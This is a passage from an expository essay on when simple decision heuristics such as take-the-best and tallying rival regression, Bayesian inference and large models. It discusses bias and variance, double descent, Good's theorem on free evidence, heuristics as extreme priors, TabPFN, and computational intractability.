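The choice is even easier when one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Take-the-best, tallying and regression will then all choose it, as long as they have the direction of each cue right. A weaker version, cumulative dominance, also requires knowing the order of the weights. For example, suppose one pile has 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and another has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, but it has more dollar coins (6 to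 3), more dollar and fifty-cent coins combined (10 to 8) and more coins overall (12 to 9). Anyone who knows which coins are worth more can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more, without knowing the coins' exact values.

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured how often these conditions hold in 51 natural datasets, on subjects from medicine to transportation. The comparison was with a linear model fitted by penalised regression, a stronger benchmark than the ordinary regression in the 20-dataset contest. These are the figures for the median dataset:

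| Share of pairs | Original numbers | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 16% | 54% |
| Cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| First cue that differs agrees with the linear model | 85% | 96% |

The first two rows include pairs that the test can't tell apart, where the linear model also guesses. Strictly noncompensatory weights were much rarer. On average, 17% of the linear models fitted to yes-or-no cues had them, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did.

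This is consistent with the last row of the table, because the later cues can overturn the first only if enough of them point the other way at once. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 2, and a coin toss sets each cue's value for each option. When the first cue separates the options, the other two reverse the decision only if both favor the other option, which happens one time in 16.

Choosing by the first cue that differs reached 96% of the linear model's accuracy in the median dataset when cues kept their original numeric values, and nearly 100% when cues were yes-or-no. But Şimşek took the order and directions of the cues from the linear model, so the rule didn't have to learn them. The study shows that a simple rule can have little extra bias in real environments, but not whether it can learn the right cues from a small sample.

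The remaining conditions mostly concern variance. In 1975 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found that tallying does well against regression when there are ten objects or fewer per cue, when a linear model can explain at most half of the variation, and when the cues are correlated. In the drug example, few objects per cue correspond to a small *n* and low predictability to a large *σ*. Correlated cues cause trouble for regression because it must divide the weight between cues that nearly duplicate each other, and a small change in the data can shift the weight from one to the other. (The optimiser had the same trouble with two highly correlated assets.)

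Correlation also helps take-the-best, which loses little by skipping a cue that repeats an earlier one. It suits tallying less well, because tallying counts the repeated evidence twice. This may be why Gigerenzer and Brighton also list low overlap between cues as a condition that favours tallying. That condition need not contradict the 1975 result, because overlap can help tallying against regression and still hurt it against take-the-best.

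Retail purchases, for example, are hard to predict. Experienced managers often treat a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for nine months. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 2008 study in which this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model of purchasing that used more information.

Another reason to ignore information, separate from variance, is that it may not change the best decision. *Compressed Environments* (Berg and Hoffrage, 2009) considers an agent who knows all the true probabilities and can compute without effort. Time of day, location and lack of sleep all help predict car accidents, but if wearing a seat belt is worthwhile even on the safest trip, the best policy is to always wear it and ignore all three. The agent can also ignore a cue whose effects cancel out. If one cue value means a 10% chance of winning 100 dollars and another means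 a 20% chance of winning 50, the expected payoff is 10 dollars either way.

In these cases, ignoring the cue neither harms nor improves the decision. For the driver who knew about the roadworks, the brake lights predicted jams but could never change her choice of road.

### Networks that fit perfectly and still predict well

Neural networks with more adjustable parameters than data points often predict very well, even though they can fit their training data perfectly, noise included. If variance kept rising as a model got more flexible, as the polynomial example suggests, these networks would predict terribly.

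Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern, which they called double descent, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account. It peaks around the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

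The drug example can show both the peak and the recovery. Suppose the researcher has two patients, aged 50 and 51, and fits a straight line to predict the effect from age, even though age makes no difference. A line has two parameters, so exactly one line passes through both points. This puts her at the interpolation threshold, where noise alone can determine the slope. Her prediction for a 60-year-old is ten times the second result minus nine times the first. Its variance is 100 + 81 = 181, compared with 0.5 for the average of the two results.

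She could also use a model flexible enough to store each patient's result exactly and predict the average for everyone else. This model also fits the sample perfectly, but its variance on new patients is only 0.5, the same as the sample mean's. A perfect fit is therefore harmless if the model's predictions are sensible between the points it has memorised. When there are more parameters than observations, many curves pass through the data, and the error depends on which one the training procedure selects.

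*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats double descent as consistent with the split of prediction error into bias and variance. The split holds for any model, but variance does not always increase with the number of parameters. A figure in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* illustrates this with polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. The fits of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both have low error, while those of degree 1 and degree 20 do worse.

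Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how one can get this result on purpose. He fits a high-degree polynomial by minimising the usual error plus a penalty,

$$\sum_j \gamma^{\,j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where *w* is the coefficient on the *j*-th power of the input. The penalty grows quickly with *j*, so the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size. Wilson calls this a soft bias, because it favours simple solutions without ruling out complex ones. A model can then have low bias and low variance together, and for this reason he considers the word "trade-off" a misnomer.

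Large networks have no such explicit penalty on high powers, but Wilson argues that they too favour simple solutions, if we measure simplicity by how far one can compress the trained network. A long-established theorem connects this to prediction. If a trained model compresses to *b* bits, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{error on training cases} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

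The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. With 50,000 training examples and a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, the second term is about 8 percentage points for *δ* = 5%. Wilson cites a 2022 bound of this type for a network with millions of parameters. It guaranteed, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on a standard image recognition test. He also reports evidence that larger networks often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones.

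Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. Dubova and colleagues suggest that common fitting procedures, such as gradient descent, steer the model towards solutions that generalise. Wilson thinks the procedure matters less, because in a large network the great majority of weight settings that fit the data also generalise well. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the network fitted the data. Networks found this way predicted new cases about as well as normally trained ones.

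The theory is still incomplete. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports exact results for linear regression and a few other simple models, but no full account for deep networks. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) argues that a single variance term is too coarse to explain the peak, because training has several sources of randomness besides the choice of sample. A perfect fit also sometimes makes predictions worse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, which barely reduces accuracy, from tempered overfitting, which clearly reduces it, and catastrophic overfitting, which makes the predictions wrong everywhere.

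### Does simplicity still protect against error?

In 2009 Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that a general-purpose method with many adjustable parameters is likely to be unstable, so a mind does better with a collection of specialised, biased rules. The 2025 paper that Gigerenzer co-wrote with Dubova concludes that simplicity improves predictions when it rests on reliable assumptions and harms them when the assumptions are wrong. It takes a different view of large models from the 2009 argument, adding that extremely flexible models can extract reliable information even from small samples.

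The argument from the number of parameters therefore fails. Wilson gives Gaussian processes as another counterexample. These statistical models are typically more flexible than neural networks, yet they often perform best relative to other methods on small datasets, where heuristics should have their greatest advantage. Averaging the predictions of several models can also reduce variance without simplifying any of them. Climate scientists combine the forecasts of dozens of different models, and random forests do the same with decision trees.

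When data are scarce, a method predicts well only if something besides the data limits how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. "Always say 0" does this by ignoring the sample, take-the-best by ignoring overlap between cues, and a large network by favouring some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Each can fail if the world doesn't match its assumption. The less-is-more effect is real, but it shows only that ignoring information beat a particular way of using it. In the drug example with 10 patients, "Always say 0" predicts better than the sample mean but worse than half the sample mean.

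Simple rules also remain competitive in some difficult cases. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out. They also think it is still unclear how well very large models predict in entirely new settings.

A good simple rule may even be easier to find with a complex model than without one. Dubova and colleagues describe research in which scientists train a large model and then compress it into a small one, which is called distillation. The small model can be about as accurate as the large one, and it captures more of the structure in the data than a small model trained directly. In one case, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral judgments and used it to improve a simpler theory of how people make such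 judgments.

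## Are successful heuristics Bayesian inference with strong assumptions?

The drug researcher predicted better by ignoring her data than by averaging them when she had fewer than 25 patients. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never expects to gain by ignoring data that are free to use. So a heuristic that wins by leaving information out must be beating something other than ideal reasoning. One proposal is that such heuristics are Bayesian inference with assumptions so strong that the data hardly matter.

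### Why free evidence never hurts an ideal reasoner

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A gambler can work out one probability that a horse will win from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, and another from everything she knows. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why she should bet on the second. Good answered that betting on more evidence has a higher expected payoff. He wasn't the first to find this. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a closely related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished for decades.

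Suppose an agent can choose one of several acts *A* now, or first observe which of several results *E* occurs, at no cost. The theorem compares the two expected utilities:

$$\underbrace{\max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)}_{\text{choose now}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)}_{\text{look first}}$$

An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all the possible results, while an agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result and can still pick the same act every time. So looking can't have a lower expected utility, and it has a higher one if some result would change her choice. Schwarz summarizes the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by noting that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

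Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set the proof out as a table, which also works for the driver choosing between the highway and the back road. These are her expected minutes when accidents cause the jams:

| | Brake lights (42% of mornings) | No brake lights (58%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 32.9 | 21.0 | 26 |
| Back road | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Better road in each column | 30 | 21.0 | 24.8 |

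If she doesn't look, she takes the highway and needs 26 minutes on average. Looking lets her choose the better road in each column, which saves an average of 1.2 minutes. But on a clear morning with brake lights, she would have done better not to look.

The theorem has several conditions. Looking must not change what the outcomes are worth, as it would if the agent read a summary of a crime novel before choosing whether to read the book. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule, keep her preferences and maximise expected utility afterwards. Finally, looking must not change her situation, but it often does when other people are involved. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives the economist Martin Osborne's example of a game in which two players each get a payoff of 2 when neither knows which of two states they are in. If the second player learns the state and the first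 player knows this, the first player changes strategy and the second gets at most 1.5.

The most important limitation for the debate about heuristics is that the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the brake lights come from cars queuing for an unrelated exit, and appear on 42% of mornings whether or not the highway is jammed. The driver still believes that they signal a jam, so she takes the back road on those mornings. Her drive averages 27.7 minutes, compared with 26 if she never looked, so the free evidence she expected to save her 1.2 minutes adds 1.7 minutes instead.

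### Free evidence and imprecise probabilities

Wheeler argues that the theorem can also fail for a single agent whose probabilities are imprecise rather than wrong. The first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions requires an agent to rank any two gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many decision theorists have dropped this requirement to let an agent leave some comparisons undecided. Such an agent may have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number.

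In Wheeler's example, the agent puts the chance that Germany wins the next World Cup between 10% and 90%. Someone tosses a fair coin and offers her a bet. She wins one euro if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Otherwise she loses one euro. She can avoid the bet by paying 50 cents.

Before she sees the coin, her chance of winning the bet is exactly one half. If *p* is Germany's chance, the two ways of winning have probabilities *p*/2 and (1 − *p*)/2, which add up to one half for any *p*. Once she sees the coin, her chance of winning depends only on Germany, so it widens to somewhere between 10% and 90% whichever side landed up, an effect statisticians call dilation.

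Suppose she judges each option by its lowest expected value across her range of probabilities. Before she sees the coin, the bet is worth 0, which is better than losing 50 cents. Afterwards its lowest expected value is −0.80, so she pays the 50 cents. If she foresees this, she prefers not to see the coin, even though looking costs nothing.

This exception depends on her cautious decision rule as well as on her imprecise probabilities. Savage argued informally that evidence is valuable because a person can always ignore what she has observed. Wheeler's agent can't, because her rule obliges her to act on the wider range. Bradley and Steele considered a more permissive rule, under which she may choose any option unless another is better according to every probability in her range. They proved that this rule sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to.

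Wheeler's argument matters in large worlds, where an agent may have no grounds for a single precise prior. But it doesn't explain why take-the-best and tallying beat regression, since none of those methods used ranges of probabilities.

### Tallying as an infinitely strong prior

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, gave a Bayesian account of those results. They started from ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

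$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w\|^2, \qquad \theta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}$$

For each pair of objects, *X* records which object each cue favors, and *y* records which object has the higher score. The first term is the error on the training data, and the second is the penalty on large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a prior on each weight, a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *η*. The standard deviation of the noise in the data is *σ*. A smaller *η* means a stronger belief that the weights are close to zero, and so a larger penalty.

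Parpart and colleagues added one assumption, that the agent knows the direction of every cue. They therefore cut off the half of each bell curve that has the wrong sign, and called the result the half-ridge model. As the prior becomes stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero. However, a paired comparison depends only on the ratios between the weights, so one can divide them all by *η* without changing any choice. After this rescaling, each weight has the same average in the limit, whatever the data:

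$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} E\!\left[\frac{w_i}{\eta} \,\Big|\, X, y\right] = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \pm 0.8$$

The sign is the known direction of the cue. Adding up cues with equal weights and the right signs is called tallying. If *η* instead grows without limit, the prior loses its influence and the model becomes ordinary regression with the signs of the weights fixed in advance. The half-ridge model therefore covers a continuum from tallying to regression.

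Parpart and colleagues tested this continuum on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, with yes-or-no cues. They trained the model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and tried 21 strengths of the prior, repeating this on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. A prior of intermediate strength gave the most accurate predictions in all 20 datasets, at every sample size. Regression also beat tallying at every sample size. This reverses the usual result and suggests that ordinary regression had lost largely because it got the directions of some cues wrong.

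Both findings depend on information that a real learner may not have. The directions came from the full dataset, including the test pairs. People can often guess directions well, as Katsikopoulos and colleagues found, but not perfectly. The best strength of the prior was also known only from its accuracy on the test pairs. The results show that some prior beats tallying on each dataset, but not that a learner with ten pairs could find it.

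### A second model for take-the-best

A stronger penalty on the weights doesn't produce take-the-best, so Parpart and colleagues built another model for it. This one learns the cues' directions from the data. It makes a separate copy of the outcome for each cue and predicts every copy from all the cues. The prior penalises only the cross-weights, which connect a cue to the copies for other cues.

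With no penalty, every copy gets the same prediction as in ordinary regression. An infinite penalty removes the cross-weights, so each cue predicts only its own copy. Each cue's weight is then 2*v* − 1, where *v* is its validity, regardless of any overlap between cues.

The model then picks the copy whose prediction has the largest absolute value and chooses the option that copy favors. Suppose three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which give weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. In a new pair, the first cue is tied, the second favors the left option and the third favors the right. The predictions are 0, +0.6 and −0.2, so the model chooses the left option. Take-the-best would do the same, since the second cue is the most valid one that separates the options. If the model instead counts the signs of the predictions, it becomes the version of tallying that learns cue directions.

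The less-is-more effect returned in these tests. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 datasets, and tallying beat it in 11. But Parpart and colleagues report that an intermediate penalty did better still in all 20, although they write in their appendix only that performance "usually" peaked at an intermediate penalty for the take-the-best version.

The derivation of take-the-best is less convincing than that of tallying. In the half-ridge model, the prior alone turns regression into tallying. In the second model, the researchers added the most distinctive part of take-the-best, the step of using only the largest prediction. That step doesn't follow from the prior or from maximising expected utility.

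You can also easily find a prior under which a rule is Bayesian. For example, a Bayesian who was certain that the drug has no effect would always say 0. So the equivalence alone doesn't explain why a heuristic succeeds. The explanation has to be that the prior fits the environment, which is close to what Gigerenzer means by ecological rationality. In the 20 datasets, assuming that cues were equally useful worked better than trusting weights estimated from a handful of pairs, but worse than letting the data modify that assumption.

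The proofs also do not show how people think. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use heuristics because the intermediate models are too hard to compute, or use something like the intermediate models and only appear to follow heuristics.

### Heuristics as a starting point for learning

If tallying is a reasonable guess that the data should be able to correct, one can build it into a statistical method. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, did this by changing the target of the penalty in ridge regression:

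$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\,\|w - w_{\text{prior}}\|^2$$

Ordinary ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, which amounts to guessing that no cue is useful. The new method pulls the weights towards those of a heuristic. These target weights are equal in size for tallying and noncompensatory for take-the-best, where each is twice as large as the next.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained these methods on 50 pairs from each of the 20 datasets. Ridge regression became less accurate when the penalty was very large, but the methods with heuristic targets predicted well at every penalty. Knowing the best penalty in advance is therefore less important for these methods, because too large a penalty only turns them into decent heuristics. But the target has to be sensible. Predictions were unreliable when the researchers shuffled the weights from ordinary regression among the cues and used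 those as the target.

They found the same pattern when they classified 478 breast tissue samples as cancerous or not. They also simulated brain scans in which the signals from successive events overlap. One standard method estimates all the events together, and another, simpler one estimates one event at a time while lumping the others together. Using the simpler method's estimates as the target gave smaller errors than either method alone.

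(These targets aren't priors in the strict sense, because the method learns them from the same data that it then uses to adjust the weights.)

### Good and bad priors

The drug example shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose the researcher's prior for the effect is a bell curve with mean *c* and variance *τ*². After seeing *n* patients with average result *x̄*, her Bayesian estimate is

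$$m = b\,\bar x + (1-b)\,c, \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

As before, the true effect is 0.2 and *σ* is 1. With 25 patients and a prior variance of 0.04, *b* is one half. If the prior is centred on 0, she therefore halves the sample mean. This is the earlier compromise, whose error of 0.02 was half that of either "always say 0" or the sample mean.

If she centres the same prior on 1, her estimate is on average 0.6 instead of 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.16, and adding the variance of 0.01 gives a total error of 0.17, more than four times that of either simple method. These are the errors at other sample sizes:

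| Patients | Always say 0 | Sample mean | Prior centred on 0 | Prior centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

The data eventually correct for the bad prior, but slowly. With 1,000 patients, the estimate that uses this prior still has an error a third higher than that of the sample mean.

The prior centred on 0 does so well partly because a variance of 0.04 happens to be ideal for an effect of 0.2. But a useful prior doesn't need to be that accurate. With 25 patients and the same variance, any centre between about −0.15 and 0.55 beats both simple methods. Even a centre of 1 does little harm if the researcher admits her uncertainty by raising the variance from 0.04 to 1. Her error then falls from 0.17 to 0.038, slightly below that of the sample mean. Most of the original error came from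 her confidence, since a variance of 0.04 put the true effect four standard deviations from her guess.

Gigerenzer and a Bayesian could agree about all of these numbers, but they would still dispute whether an agent facing a new problem has a good enough prior and whether it can carry out the calculation, which often takes a great deal of computation. If the agent lacks a good enough prior or can't do the calculation, a simple rule may be the better choice. But the agent still has to decide which rule suits the problem, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that choosing a heuristic is much like choosing a prior.

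### Stopping early when the evidence may be unreliable

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, June 2026) presents a result in which heuristics would have an advantage even if computation were unlimited. The result concerns an agent that doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. It comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which agents choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity depends on how good the expected outcomes are and on how the agent's beliefs would change.

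The agent wants to know a state *s* and looks up cues *c* one at a time. A single unknown number, *τ*, determines how precise its prior and all its cues are. In Bogdan's theory, the expected benefit of looking up the *k*-th cue is

$$I(s;\, c_k \mid c_{1:k-1}) \;-\; I(\tau;\, c_k \mid c_{1:k-1})$$

The first term is the information the cue is expected to give about the state. It shrinks as cues accumulate. The second is the information the cue is expected to give about *τ*. In the theory, this counts against using the cue, because the agent commits itself further to a view of its own reliability. Bogdan proves that the agent should use every cue if the variance of its beliefs about *τ* is below a threshold, and stop early if the variance is above it. In a simulation with 30 cues, the best number to use fell from all 30 at a variance of 0.05 to 5 at a variance of 2.

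This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the agent isn't maximising expected utility. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if expected utility replaced expected free energy. Uncertain evidence alone doesn't produce it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to agents who update on evidence they are unsure about, and free information still never lowers their expected utility. The case for stopping early therefore depends on accepting that learning about one's own reliability is a disadvantage in itself.

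The theorem is also narrow in other ways. It describes the average over possible cues, but the benefit of further cues changed sign exactly once in only 198 of 1,000 simulated runs. In a simpler version with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy for only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

Bogdan also proves that the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Three cues with validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet this condition, since their log odds are 2.2, 0.85 and 0.41. But with such noncompensatory cues, an agent that used all three would also make the same choices, so the match with take-the-best comes from the cues' weights, not from uncertainty about *τ*.

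Bogdan tested the theory on seven language models, which answered 45 questions with five different amounts of written reasoning. The theory predicts that longer reasoning should reduce accuracy on questions where a model can't distinguish its reliable inferences from its unreliable ones, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. Longer reasoning reduced accuracy on these questions by about 17 percentage points (95% credible interval 8 to 26). There was no such reduction on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The overall result fits the prediction, but the experiment didn't measure free energy, and long reasoning could reduce accuracy for other reasons, such as accumulating errors.

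### Networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

TabPFN, a neural network for making predictions from tables of data, addresses both the choice of prior and the amount of computation Bayesian inference requires. Noah Hollmann and colleagues described it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, January 2025). They wrote a program that generates artificial tables from random networks of causes and effects. They then trained the network on more than 100 million of these tables to predict hidden outcomes from the rest of each table.

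This training teaches the network to approximate Bayes' rule, because the Bayesian prediction scores best on average over the artificial tables. The program that generates the tables serves as the prior. In the drug example, one could draw many possible effects from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.04, simulate 25 patients for each, and train a network to predict the result of the 26th. The network would learn to halve the sample mean without being given the formula. Most of the computation happens during training, so predictions for a new table take seconds.

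Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. It was more accurate on average than the best earlier methods, most of which combine many decision trees. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

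TabPFN succeeds on small tables, where simple methods were expected to do best. It is far more complex than any regression, but it has already learned from millions of artificial tables what patterns to expect. Its success adds to the evidence from Gaussian processes that complexity itself isn't the problem when data are scarce. As with any prior, its assumptions could mislead it on tables that look nothing like the artificial ones.

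The comparison didn't include take-the-best or tallying, and its "small" tables usually had hundreds or thousands of rows. The heuristics performed best with two to ten objects. At that size, a person's guesses about the direction of each cue can be more informative than the data, and a network given only unlabelled columns of numbers can't make those guesses.

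## Does limited computing power favour heuristics over approximations?

TabPFN makes predictions in seconds because its developers did most of the computing in advance. An agent without such preparation must do the Bayesian calculation when the problem comes up, and it often lacks the time. A common argument for heuristics is that exact reasoning takes too much computation, so real agents need simple rules. Bayesians usually reply that an approximate answer is good enough. Results from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, show that this reply fails in general, but also that finding a good set of simple rules can be very hard.

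### The most probable explanation

Suppose a lamp stays off if its bulb is dead or its fuse has blown, and works otherwise. The two faults are independent, and each has a probability of 10%. If the lamp is off, the probability of each fault rises to about 53%. Someone who judged the faults one at a time would conclude that both had happened, but the probability of that is only 5%. The most probable explanations are that only the bulb is dead or that only the fuse has blown, at 47% each.

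The agent has to compare combinations of hypotheses. Two yes-or-no hypotheses give four combinations, 30 give about a billion, and 60 give about 10¹⁸. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would take about a second for 30 hypotheses and more than 36 years for 60.

In general, the agent has a set of hypotheses *H*, some observations *d*, and a network *K* that records how all of these depend on one another. It looks for the assignment *T* of "true" or "false" to every hypothesis that has the highest probability:

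$$\arg\max_{T}\; P\big(T(H) \mid d, K\big)$$

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij use the problem of finding the most probable explanation as their example because it appears in Bayesian models of vision, language and how people infer each other's intentions.

A problem with a huge number of combinations can still be easy if some method can skip nearly all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), and the results in this section rely on this conjecture.

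Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent who has to schedule meetings, meals and dental appointments. Suppose she can easily turn any scheduling task into a map for her child to colour with three crayons, so that no neighbouring areas match. If she can also easily turn the coloured map back into a schedule, colouring maps must be at least as hard as scheduling, which is NP-hard. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is also NP-hard.

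### Approximate answers are hard too

Some cognitive scientists accept that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible but say that people approximate it. Kwisthout and his co-authors pointed out in response that finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard. Even finding one with a probability of at least *q* is NP-hard, for any *q* between 0 and 1, so lowering the standard from 90% to 1% doesn't make the problem tractable.

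Sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty either, according to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The driver in the first example used Bayes' rule to get the 43% chance of a jam in the mornings she imagined. Without the rule, she could imagine both the traffic and the brake lights, and keep only the mornings that match what she sees. With one signal, 42% of the imagined mornings match. With 30 independent signals, each with an even chance of matching, she would have to imagine about a billion mornings to get one match. Better sampling methods avoid this waste in many problems, but no fast method can avoid it in every problem.

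Restricting the problems does help. Suppose 60 hypotheses form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before. We can then work along the chain, storing only the probabilities of the most probable combination so far that ends in "true" and the most probable that ends in "false". Each step compares two ways of reaching "true" and two ways of reaching "false". The search finds the exact answer with about 240 multiplications instead of 10¹⁸ comparisons.

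Tree-width measures how far a network is from such a simple shape. A chain has a tree-width of 1, and a densely connected network has a high one. For yes-or-no hypotheses, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the tree-width but only in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Finding the most probable explanation is therefore tractable if the tree-width stays below a fixed limit. Kwisthout and colleagues conclude that approximation algorithms run fast and perform well only on the kinds of problem for which exact or approximate computation is tractable. They therefore want Bayesian modellers to state which restrictions they assume and prove that these are enough to make the computation tractable.

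### Hard problems and typical problems

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every input, but not how often hard inputs occur or how large a problem must be before the difficulty matters. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, Gigerenzer's example of an intractable problem, is NP-hard. Yet in 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues found a tour of 49 American cities and proved it was the shortest, largely by hand.

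NP-hardness is also a property of the problem, so it limits heuristics as much as approximations. If no fast program can always find an explanation with a probability of at least *q*, then no fast heuristic can, so the result can't show that heuristics are more accurate. Their defenders have to argue that an agent doesn't need to come close to the best explanation in every possible world, as long as it does well in its own. But an approximation may also do well in that world, even if it fails in others.

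### The best program for a machine

Given this, it makes more sense to compare programs by their results on a particular machine in a particular environment. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛 is the set of all programs it can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in the environments **E**. *V* automatically accounts for thinking time, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes far longer than the game allows scores badly because it loses on time.

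The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer, and Russell and Subramanian note that the agent itself doesn't need to contain one. For example, the driver in the city full of roadworks follows the rule "take the road that was fastest yesterday". Her rule leads to the same choices an ideal reasoner would make, so no program can save her more driving time. A program that calculated expected utilities would take longer to reach the same decisions. Her rule is therefore bounded-optimal in that city, though it contains no probabilities or utilities.

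Russell and Subramanian also worked out the best program for a simple kind of machine that has a stock of decision rules, each with a running time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer. The machine runs some of the rules in a fixed order until the list or the time runs out, then acts on the answer of the completed rule with the highest *q*. If the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the single rule with the highest *q* among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the reward by *c*, the best program is the single rule with the highest *q* − *ct*.

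An uncertain deadline makes the choice harder. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 |

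The 7-second rule gives the best answers but isn't the best program, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing. Running the 2-second rule first provides an answer if time runs out early, but it also delays the 5-second rule. In this example, the two effects cancel out.

In a larger simulation, a mail sorter did better with a sequence of rules than with any single rule. It read the zip code on each letter and had to send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrived at a random time. It could use 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best sorting speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as the gaps between letters became more irregular.

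The mail sorter doesn't compute expected utilities when a letter arrives. Its designers did that beforehand, to choose the sequence. However, Russell and Subramanian considered only programs of this form, and a rule could itself contain an expected utility calculation. They show that the best program sometimes contains no such calculation, but they don't show how often.

### Allowing for a faster machine

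A small change in the machine can change which program is exactly optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, similar to the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l'$$

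*V\** is the program's worst result in environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the same machine running *k* times faster. The program meets this standard if running it on a faster machine is enough to match any rival.

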